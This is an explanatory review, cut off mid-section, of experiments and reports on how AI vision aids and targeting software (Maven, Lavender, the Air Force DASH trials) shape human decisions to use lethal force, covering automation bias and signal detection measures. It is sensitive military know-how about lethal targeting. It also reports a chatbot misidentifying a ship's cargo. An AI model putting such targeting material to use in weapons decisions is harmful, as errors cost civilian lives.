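# Measured effects of AI decision support on human judgement in military targeting

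## What a vision aid does and how its effect on judgement is measured

A vision aid is software that detects objects in images or video and marks each one with a box and a label. It is a type of decision-support system, which is software that gives a person information or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. Armed forces now use vision aids when deciding what to attack, and researchers have begun to measure whether the labels change those decisions in a small number of experiments.

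In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) presented Australian officer cadets with a scene much like this one. A gunner sits in a shelter 500 metres from a checkpoint and controls a remote weapon through a camera, a screen and a mouse. Colleagues are on foot near the checkpoint. The gunner may fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and civilians in the area also carry weapons. A figure comes out of a cabin and lifts a long, dark object, and a box marked "rifle" appears around the object on the screen.

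The gunner can make two kinds of error. A wrongful shot is firing at someone who should be spared, such as a man with a camera. A missed threat is not firing when the object is a rifle.

### How a detector arrives at "rifle"

A computer receives a video frame as a grid of numbers, with a red, green and blue value for each pixel. An object detector turns that grid into a list of labelled boxes around objects. Modern detectors use a neural network, a many-layered calculation whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect images in which people have drawn the boxes and named the contents, rather than writing down what a rifle, for example, looks like. A training program then adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network's boxes come close to the ones people drew.

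In use, the network outputs many candidate boxes for each frame. Each candidate has four numbers that define a rectangle, plus a score for every class the network is trained to detect, say 0.81 for "rifle" and 0.07 for "phone". The software discards candidates whose best score falls below a threshold, removes duplicates that overlap on the same object, and draws the rest. The confidence score of 0.81 can be read as an 81 per cent chance that the object is a rifle only if developers have checked, on similar footage, that about 81 in 100 boxes with that score are right. Lowering the threshold catches more real rifles but also mislabels more cameras and broom handles as rifles.

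The reasons detectors err are fairly well understood. A network can only assign the classes it learned, so it may label an unfamiliar object as whatever it most resembles. Blur, darkness and distance remove the detail that separates one class from another. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that performance can also fall quickly when the scene differs from the training data. An adversary can exploit the same weakness. Small stickers on a stop sign, for example, have led self-driving cars to misread it. These failures are awkward for the gunner because a wrong box looks just like a right one. The detector also tends to be least reliable on poor images, which are the ones where the gunner most wants help.

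### Where the aid sits in targeting

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses American, NATO and Australian doctrine into a cycle of four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify and list targets and choose the means of attack; forces find and attack the targets; analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back.

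A planned strike involves several separate judgements. Someone detects an object, someone identifies it, and staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and their property. In British doctrine, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser then says whether the force could lawfully strike and a policy adviser says whether it should. The commentary gives the hypothetical example of an enemy commander in a crowded district. Analysts have identified him and the damage estimate is within limits, but the strike would wreck ceasefire talks he has joined. A human commander has to weigh that and approve or refuse the strike.

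A vision aid contributes only to detection and identification, but its mistakes can affect later steps. If it labels a bus as a troop carrier and nobody notices, the lawyer will assess an attack on a troop carrier.

The gunner at the checkpoint goes through the whole sequence alone, without advisers, in seconds, under rules of engagement that others wrote beforehand. Even a correct "rifle" label doesn't establish hostile intent, which the order to open fire depends on, because a civilian in this area may carry a rifle.

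A label on a video feed also differs from the output of a system that nominates or ranks targets. The label describes something the operator can see, so the operator can check it against the picture. A nominated target may come from correlations in data, for instance because a person's movements resemble those of known suspects, as Blanchard and Bruun describe. There may be no picture to check it against. Ranking also steers the user's attention towards some candidates and away from others before any judgement begins. In either case, a false output causes harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it, but the person has a much better chance of catching the error with a label. Results from experiments on labels therefore do not apply to ranked target lists without further evidence.

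The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military, combines the two functions. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by labelling drone imagery. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that the platform now merges object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records and logistics data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes a screen on which yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. The system also proposes a weapon for each target, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*.

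Pentagon officials quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran. Palantir says in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) that the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. These reports don't show how often the boxes were right, how often a person overruled one, or how long people had to think. The War on the Rocks commentary divides a day by a thousand strikes to get 86 seconds per decision, which assumes that one person made the decisions in a row. Many teams work in parallel, and staff may prepare a target well before the strike.

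### Deferring too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a gunner fires because the box is labelled "rifle" although the picture shows a camera. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the aid gave no prompt, as when no box appears and the gunner overlooks a rifle in plain view. These terms describe how the aid misled someone, so they do not correspond exactly to wrongful shots and missed threats. For example, a gunner who holds fire because the aid labelled a rifle "camera" has made a commission error that results in a missed threat.

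Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is as good as the alternative. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the USS Vincennes to show how much harm rejecting a machine's output can do. The American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and according to the paper, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's own combat system. Calibrated reliance lies between the two tendencies and means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

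Nobody achieves that perfectly, and a single mistake is poor evidence of bias. Suppose an aid is right 95 times in 100, the gunner unaided is right 80 times, and nothing on the screen distinguishes the aid's good calls from its bad ones. The gunner then does best by following the aid every time, and will still make five errors. To demonstrate automation bias, an experimenter has to show more than the error, for instance that the participant could have seen the label was wrong, or gave the aid more weight than its record justified.

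### What the experiments compare

Experimenters measure reliance, meaning how much a person's decisions change with the aid's output. They measure it by behaviour, because people who say they trust an aid may still ignore it, and people who say they distrust it may still follow it. They seldom need a working detector. For example, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues overlaid imitation labels on filmed scenes, which let them decide exactly when the simulated software would be wrong.

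The simplest design compares decisions made with and without the aid. It tests whether people do better with the aid, which is what a defence ministry would ask first, but it can hide the aid's influence on individual decisions. If half the labels in the test are correct and half are incorrect, a participant who follows every label does better on some clips and worse on others, and their average score may not change.

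Comparing correct with incorrect labels gets around this. Participants see the same footage under different labels, and reliance is the gap between the two rates of fire:

reliance = P(shoot, given the label "rifle") − P(shoot, given the label "camera")

A participant who ignores the labels scores 0, and one who always follows them scores 1. If 70 per cent of participants shoot under the first label and 40 per cent under the second, the gap is 0.30. The Australian experiments used correct labels, incorrect labels and no label, which allows both comparisons.

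Other researchers ask people to judge first, then show them advice and let them revise. Kahn and colleagues had West Point cadets sort aircraft into their own side's and the enemy's by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. A recommendation followed, and the cadets could keep their answer or change it. This gives four possible results when the advice contradicts the first answer:

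| | Participant switches | Participant keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | correct use | algorithm aversion |
| Advice is incorrect | automation bias | correct rejection |

The names in the table favour the theory, since a participant may switch to a wrong answer out of reasonable doubt. Kahn and colleagues reduce that problem by scoring only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The design may also understate reliance in a live feed, because people who have just committed to an answer may be slow to abandon it, whereas the gunner sees the figure and the box together and has no first answer to defend.

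A participant who follows bad advice from an algorithm might follow it just as readily from a person. To test whether the source matters, Kahn and colleagues attributed some recommendations to an AI algorithm and others to a human analyst. They also varied whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing or was still in training. If participants change their answers equally often for both sources, they are deferring to advice in general rather than showing automation bias.

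### Why total accuracy can mislead

With any design, researchers must decide what to count. The share of correct decisions is not enough, as an invented example shows. Suppose a group of gunners watches 100 clips without an aid, 50 of armed figures and 50 of unarmed ones, and then watches a matched set with an aid.

| | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Armed figures shot (of 50) | 40 | 46 |
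| Missed threats | 10 | 4 |
| Unarmed figures spared (of 50) | 45 | 39 |
| Wrongful shots | 5 | 11 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 85 | 85 |

Accuracy is 85 per cent both times, so a study that reported only accuracy would find no effect, even though missed threats fell from 10 to 4 and wrongful shots more than doubled. An aid with a low threshold could cause this by labelling any long, dark object a "rifle".

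Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, describes the change with two numbers. Let H be the share of armed figures shot and F the share of unarmed figures shot, and let z convert a share into its position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well the gunners tell armed from unarmed figures. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence they need before they shoot, and a negative value means they lean towards shooting. In the example, d′ barely changes, from 2.12 to 2.18, while c falls from 0.22 to −0.32, so the gunners tell armed from unarmed figures about as well as before but need less evidence before they shoot.

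The even split between armed and unarmed clips also makes the aid look better than it would where few people are armed. Suppose that only 100 of every 1,000 people at a real checkpoint are armed, and that the gunners' error rates stay the same. Without the aid they would miss 20 threats and shoot 90 unarmed people. With it they would miss 8 and shoot 198. Total errors would rise from 110 to 206, although the same error rates left overall accuracy unchanged in the laboratory.

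Researchers and officials differ in what they expect these measures to show. Some expect operators to defer to the aid, so that incorrect labels lead them into errors they would not have made alone. Others expect the aid to improve operators' judgement, because it detects things they miss and they can still overrule it when it is wrong. Still others expect operators to largely disregard the aid and rely on what they see themselves.

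## The case that operators will defer to the aid

The argument that operators will defer to a vision aid doesn't assume that they are careless. It applies to a conscientious gunner too, and it starts from the cost of checking. Suppose the aid labels 99 objects in 100 correctly. To check a label, the gunner has to zoom in or wait for the figure to turn, and 99 times in 100 the picture will bear the label out. A rough formula gives the value of a single check:

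value of a check = P(label is wrong) × P(the check reveals the error) × harm avoided

A better detector makes each check less likely to catch an error. If the error rate falls from 10 in 100 to 1 in 100, a check is a tenth as likely to catch one, but it takes the gunner just as long. Operators who respond sensibly to experience will therefore check less as the aid improves, and they will be out of practice when a wrong label does appear. Even if a wrongful shot does enough harm to justify checking at one error in a thousand, the gunner feels the delay from every check immediately and may never find out whom a mistaken shot killed.

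*Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press article in Aviation Today, lists several other reasons, which concern how people treat a computer that shares their work. People tend to make less effort in a group than alone, even when the other member is a computer. They feel less responsible for tasks they share with it. They also tend to see the computer as an authority smarter than they are, and may follow it against contrary evidence.

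Divided attention adds to the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that operators monitor an automated system less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. This complacency appeared in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. If that holds for targeting, experience will protect operators less than a defence ministry might expect.

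### Flight-simulation experiments in the 1990s

Much of the early evidence comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied cockpit automation for NASA. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on the project, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights of 8 minutes 20 seconds. They used a joystick to keep a moving target aligned with a symbol for their aircraft while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point.

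Half the students also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the monitor gave no message for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students that the monitor was fallible and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Correct responses | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor correct (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
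| Monitor gave no message (6 events) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Monitor gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka gives no score for the unaided group on the six events with wrong instructions. The figure of about 6 comes from subtracting that group's other scores from its total.

The monitor added about 11 correct responses to its users' scores and took away about 6, so they still did better overall. They would have scored about 95 if they had handled the monitor's 12 failures as well as the unaided group handled the same events. They made omission errors on an average of 2.44 of the six events without a message, compared with 0.18 in the unaided group, and commission errors on an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one aided participant made no commission errors, and 23 per cent followed every wrong instruction.

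This is good evidence of automation bias, because the students could have avoided the errors. The correct information was on the same screen, they knew it was more reliable than the monitor, and the unaided group had little trouble reading it. The students also underrated the monitor, estimating on average that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. People can apparently underrate an aid and still follow it into errors that are easy to see. It is therefore less reassuring that no participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of a robot adviser in military dilemmas, described following the robot blindly.

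Students who agreed that the monitor let them "off-load responsibility" for the task made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought the monitor failed more often made fewer commission errors. The second finding fits the idea that people learn to stop checking an aid with a good record, but the cause could run the other way, since students who checked more would also have noticed more failures.

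Skitka then tested remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in crews of two. Some were told they must verify whatever the monitor displayed, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each of its instructions. Neither measure significantly reduced commission errors, and working in pairs did not either. Explaining the two kinds of error to participants beforehand reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but made no significant difference to omission errors.

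Adding a second person and requiring operators to verify the aid's advice are natural safeguards for a weapon too, so these results are discouraging. But they come from only 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. The second crew member also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

Students earning course credit may not take a simulated gauge very seriously, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers, in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology*, also found errors among professional pilots in simulated flights. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A gunner who fired at a man with a camera might likewise sincerely report having seen a rifle.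 Interviews after an attack are therefore a poor way to find out whether the gunner relied on the label or the picture.

### Marked and unmarked targets

A box on a video feed can also mislead viewers by drawing their attention away from everything outside it. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, eight of them military, searched scenes of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. For half the targets, an arrow on the display pointed towards the target and became a lock-on symbol when the target came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which participants did not expect but had been told to report before anything else.

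The cues helped participants find the expected targets but made them more likely to overlook the nuclear device. The increase in misses was smaller when the symbol lay over the target's position in the scene than when it stayed in the centre of the display. A vision aid's box also lies over the object, so the increase may be smaller for the gunner too.

*Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001) used a task closer to a drone operator's. Sixteen military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were either always right or right 75 per cent of the time. Yeh's dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), reports that people noticed more of the unexpected targets beside a cued object when the cues were only partly reliable. The argument about the effort of checking predicts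 this result, because people with more reliable cues have less reason to look elsewhere.

The samples are small, and surprise targets may be even rarer in a real search than in these scenes. Still, the experiments show an error that tests of correct and incorrect labels can miss. At the checkpoint, the aid might correctly box a man carrying a rifle while an unmarked second gunman, or a child, stands a few metres away. The decision to fire may then be wrong even though the gunner has judged the label correctly.

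### The simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide whether to kill in a simulation. Participants took a drone to 12 destinations, some occupied by enemies and others by civilians. The researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that participants couldn't avoid harm by never firing.

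At each destination, participants saw eight grey aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Every photograph carried a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

A robot then agreed or disagreed with the participants, who chose again, rated their confidence again and decided whether to launch a missile. The robot had told them that it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes, and had stressed that the final decision was theirs. It did not actually process the images. It contradicted participants in half the trials, whether they were right or wrong, and they received no feedback on who had been correct.

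The first experiment used 135 students, who met a life-sized humanoid robot either in the room or as a projection. The second used 423 American adults online.

| | Students in the laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept first judgement when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed first judgement when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
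| Final judgement correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decision went against first judgement when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Random advice lowered accuracy this much because the participants' initial judgements were better than chance. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random is wrong in 65 per cent of those cases. After a disagreement, the online group was less accurate than chance. Accuracy barely changed when the robot agreed, so the loss over all 12 trials was about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

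The robot's appearance made little difference. Students reversed their decisions about as often for the projection as for the robot in the room. Online, participants reversed theirs in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with the humanoid and 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. The text-box result is useful because a text box is much closer to a label on a screen than a talking humanoid is.

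Participants used some judgement about when to defer to the robot. Students who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who reversed. In both experiments, people were also less willing to change a judgement of "civilian" than one of "enemy". If gunners behave the same way, deference would lead to more missed threats and fewer wrongful shots than the overall reversal rate suggests.

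### How far the result carries over to targeting

Neither sample consisted of soldiers, and training might make people quicker to trust their own judgement. Experiments with military samples, including the West Point cadets, test this possibility directly. The task is a more serious limitation. Holbrook and colleagues adjusted its difficulty in pilot tests so that participants would be neither very sure of their answers nor merely guessing, and they acknowledge that it does not resemble real military threat detection.

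Participants also had nothing to check the advice against, because the symbol had gone and looking longer at the photograph could not bring it back. The experiment therefore measures how people treat advice when they have only a weak memory to compare it with. The gunner at the checkpoint still has the figure on the screen and can compare the object with the label. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and failed to use them, which is closer to what we would expect if people defer to an aid to avoid the effort of checking.

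It is also debatable whether the participants reasoned badly. Let p be the probability that a person is right and q the probability that the robot is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. When the two disagree,

P(robot is right) = q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

If the robot is right more often than the participant, it is also more likely to be right when they disagree. A participant who is right 72 per cent of the time and assumes that the robot is right 85 per cent of the time should put the chance that the robot is right in a disagreement at about 69 per cent, and should switch. Participants in the online experiment did think the robot was better at the task, rating its ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. The main sign that they were wrong was how often it disagreed with them. On the assumptions in this example, they would have expected about four disagreements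 in 12 trials and got six, which is weak evidence that the robot was answering at random.

Participants followed the robot far more than its accuracy warranted, but they had little chance to discover how inaccurate it was. They mistakenly assumed that an untested machine could do the job well. Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which seems fair. The experiments don't show whether the trust was specific to machines, because no group received the same random advice from a person.

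Even with these limits, the result is relevant to poor images, where the gunner is unsure and the detector performs worst. Holbrook and colleagues found that unsure people deferred most readily. A gunner with a clear view of the object may behave quite differently, and neither experiment tested this.

Deference might also weaken the judgement that is meant to catch the aid's errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. In one of the paper's three experiments, they kept making the same errors after the researchers withdrew the AI, and extended the bias to ambiguous images. If that happens with vision aids, switching the labels off would not immediately restore the operator's independent judgement.

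### Reports from operations

The best-known operational claim concerns Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence reportedly used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call, drawing on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each nomination before approving it. According to the report, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army had earlier checked a sample of Lavender's nominations, found about 90 per cent of them correct and authorised wide use of the system.

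The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The accounts differ on both what the software did and how carefully people checked it, and outsiders have no records that would settle either point.

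The officers' account, if accurate, is alarming, because confirming that a person is male catches a false nomination only when the person is a woman. But it doesn't measure automation bias. If commanders decided from a 90 per cent success rate that a brief check was enough, the short approval time reflects a policy, and the officer who followed it may have had no strong opinion of the software. Approval time also doesn't show how much a decision depended on the aid. An officer can approve a correct nomination quickly for good reasons, such as colleagues having already examined the file. Measuring reliance would require separate approval rates for false and true nominations, and showing that the software made decisions worse would require the error rate of officers who worked without it.

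Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported a more recent case for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military circulated a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which summarises CNN's account, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii had used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship, combining public information with secret intercepts, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

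Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the report and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used. The story comes from four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's request for comment.

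The case is less direct evidence of deference to AI than it first seems. Most of the officials who acted on the report apparently didn't know that AI had helped to produce it, so they were trusting an intelligence report from a colleague. Only the analyst clearly relied on the chatbot, and the published accounts don't describe what checks the analyst made. The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it put a doubtful conclusion into a format that readers were used to trusting. People did catch the error, but very late.

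Journalists also learn of cases like these only because something went wrong, or nearly did, and somebody was willing to talk. They usually don't hear about a chatbot's mistake if an analyst spots and deletes it, and they can't report one that nobody discovers, so the published cases could overstate or understate how often people defer. Analysts might also have misread some cargoes without a chatbot, but there is no matching set of ships assessed that way for comparison. One would expect to see a single accepted error eventually whether analysts caught 99 in 100 of the chatbot's mistakes or none.

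## The case that the aid improves targeting judgement

The case for vision aids starts from the mistakes people make without them. A tired gunner looking at a blurred figure may shoot a man with a camera even if no software has drawn a box around him. On this view, the aid is worth using if gunners make fewer mistakes with it than without it. If a gunner misidentifies one figure in five alone and one in ten with the aid, fewer civilians and friendly soldiers get shot, even though some of the remaining errors begin with a wrong label. The gunner can also overrule the software when it mislabels a figure.

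People do misidentify targets. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011), a Canadian defence report, cites estimates that put the rate of friendly fire in the two world wars at 10 to 15 per cent, and another that attributes nearly 80 per cent of British casualties in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. Because the Gulf War figure is a share of casualties, it rises when the enemy inflicts few losses, even if soldiers misidentify targets no more often. The causes of misidentification are less disputable. Sensors and weapons now reach further than people can reliably identify what they see, dust and smoke hide markings, and opponents often wear no uniform.

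Laboratory work suggests that an unaided person's judgement shifts easily. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) describes an experiment in which 28 Canadian reservists moved through a simulated village, telling enemies from friends and neutral people. When the instructions led them to expect a threat, they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies somewhat more often, although the difference was marginal. In another experiment, participants tended to shoot more friends when some might have a conspicuous feature that normally marked an enemy. The gunner at the checkpoint faces the same difficulty because civilians there carry weapons.

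### Experiments with friend-or-foe aids

Most direct tests of whether an aid reduces such errors are more than ten years old and studied devices much simpler than a vision aid. An identify-friend-or-foe device sends a signal to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier or vehicle replies. A blue-force tracker shows the positions of friendly units on a map.

Bryant and Smith tested simulated versions of both on 24 volunteers, mostly students and staff of the defence laboratory, in a modified computer game. Each volunteer guarded a checkpoint as figures came past one at a time, and judged them by their weapon, uniform and way of walking, and by whether they were aiming a rifle. Volunteers in pilot studies had been so afraid of shooting friendly figures that they held fire too often, so Bryant and Smith added a warning to the instructions that enemy fighters planned to attack an orphanage.

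The volunteers did the task three times, once without an aid, once with a rifle-mounted light that turned blue for a friend, and once with a hand-held map that showed friends as blue dots. Both aids significantly increased the share of enemies shot and reduced the share of friends shot. Sensitivity (d′) also rose, so the volunteers were better at telling friend from enemy with the aids.

Supporters of vision aids hope for that improvement, but the aids in this experiment worked perfectly, and a light that always identifies a friend almost gives people the answer. The result shows that people will use good information when they have it, although some of Skitka's students failed to use accurate gauges.

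In a second experiment, with another 24 volunteers, the blue dots lagged ten seconds behind the figures in two of the four rounds. The volunteers still shot over 90 per cent of the enemies, but they shot significantly more friends than they did with the live map. Telling them about the lag made no detectable difference. When the map went live again in the last round, the error rate returned to its starting level, which makes fatigue an unlikely explanation for the increase.

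The volunteers could have ignored the lagging map and relied on the uniforms, so this looks like automation bias. But every round included a map, so the experiment can't show whether an outdated map is worse than none. It does show that an aid's benefit can depend on a seemingly small fault, and that a general warning may not help people work around it.

In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements* (2003), 12 American military police soldiers fired live ammunition from rifles fitted with a combat identification system that was either 100 or 60 per cent reliable. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and visibility significantly affected their performance. That supports the claim that poor images cause errors, but a sample of 12 is too small to estimate precisely how much a less reliable aid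 worsens performance.

### Telling people how far to trust the aid

A friend-or-foe device gives a clear answer only when a transponder replies. Without a reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed. The user has to decide how much weight to give the missing reply, which depends on how often transponders fail.

Suppose a gunner meets 50 enemies and 50 friends. If 40 of the friends have working transponders, the light stays dark for 60 targets, and 50 of those (83 per cent) are enemies. If only 25 have working transponders, the light stays dark for 75 targets, and 67 per cent are enemies. The gunner should need more evidence before firing in the second case. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for targets that leave the light dark, if a wrongful shot and a missed threat count as equally bad:

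best c = ln[P(friend, given a dark light) / P(enemy, given a dark light)] / d′

The best criterion for a gunner with a d′ of 2.12 is −0.76 with the better transponders and −0.33 with the worse ones. Gunners rely too much on the unlit light if their criterion is below the best value, which makes them readier to shoot, and too little if it is above. Both best values rise if a wrongful shot counts as worse than a missed threat.

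Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) measured reliance by comparing people's actual criterion with the best one for the aid they were using. According to Bryant, whose project included the work, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but the link between believed reliability and reliance was weak. Participants relied on the aid appropriately when the researchers told them its true reliability.

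This is a better result for aids than anything in the lagging-map experiment, and the difference may be due to what the participants learned. Users can use a reliability figure to decide how much weight to give an unlit light, but users who are warned that the map is ten seconds old still have to work out where each friend has gone. A vision aid could display a reliability figure too, if developers had measured it on similar footage.

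A follow-up experiment varied how users activated the device and the form of its answer. Both changes affected how much people said they trusted the device, but generally not how much they relied on it. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying the aid's reliability. Sensitivity improved when a graphic faded as the aid became less reliable, and people relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol, instead of two, showed both the identification and the reliability.

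Aided target recognition, the US Army's term for software that helps soldiers find and identify targets, is closer to a vision aid. The military searchers in Yeh's experiments found cued targets more easily but missed more of the unexpected ones. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes a Canadian study of a similar system, which was usually 50 to 100 per cent reliable and could be biased towards detecting soldiers or civilians. Hollands, one of the researchers, told the magazine that people detected targets much better with the system than without it, whatever its bias. However, people who knew the bias identified more targets in line with it.

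Both findings could be true of the same gunner. An aid that is biased towards the label "soldier" could improve detection and still increase wrongful shots, as in the invented example of the 100 clips.

### The US Air Force trials of 2025

The US Air Force has more recently tested software that does much more than labelling. Its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are short trials in which companies build tools for military planners. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* covers the second trial, held in summer 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* covers the third, held in September 2025.

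| | DASH-2 | DASH-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Match a weapon to a target | Solve varied problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting ship |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Up to 90% faster than people |
| Options produced | 3 by people, 10 by software | More by software |
| Viable options | Not all of the software's | 48% of people's, 97% of the best tool's |

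The DASH-2 figure leaves out the time needed to check the options. Major General Robert Claude, who took part, told The War Zone that some of them weren't workable. For example, the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. If an officer needed a minute to check each of the ten options, the job would take about ten minutes instead of eight seconds. That would still be faster than 16 minutes, but by a much smaller margin.

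For DASH-3, the Air Force itself judged which plans were viable, and the headline result compares the best of several companies' tools with the human plans in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense other reasons for caution. The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, deliberately put them under stress and gave them unclassified substitutes for the networks they knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the data and translated the text for its software beforehand. Human planners working on a familiar problem with their usual systems might have scored well above 48 per cent.

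Still, wars do produce unfamiliar problems and tired staff, so a tool that copes with them has value. But a score for machine-made plans doesn't measure what people do with them. A commander wants to know how good the final choice is, and that depends on whether planners accept the good plans and catch the bad ones. If they replaced one in five of the best tool's plans at random with their own, the share of viable plans would fall from 97 to about 87 per cent, but it would rise if they could recognise the faulty 3 per cent. To measure the tool's effect on final choices, the Air Force would have to score the plans people settled on with the tool and compare them with the plans that similar people made without it.

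DASH-2 came closer to that, because human-only teams competed against teams of people and software. However, the figures Claude gave cover how fast the software produced options and how many, with no error rate for either kind of team. A viable plan may also be wrong to carry out, like the strike on a commander who has joined ceasefire talks.

In another trial, a four-day simulated battle in June 2025, the Air Force's battle lab at Nellis directly tested target recommendations from software developed under the Maven Smart System. Observers compared the recommendations with the assessments of experienced personnel, the military historian Zita Ballinger Fletcher reported from an Air Force release. According to the release, human judgement was "complementary" to the machine's output, and the lab used the more accurate human information to refine the algorithms. "Complementary" would be an important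 finding if it meant that people and software made different mistakes, since each could then correct the other, but without error rates it is only the organisers' impression.

### Analysts with and without AI

A German experiment measured how an aid changed people's own answers. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) asked soldiers to assess the 2017 poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun using 50 news articles, only about a third of which were directly useful. Fourteen soldiers, chosen at random, used an AI tool that answered questions with references, summarised texts and highlighted names and places. Another 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search.

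The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer factual and analytical questions and five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. The researchers scored the soldiers against seven experienced analysts, who worked without the AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

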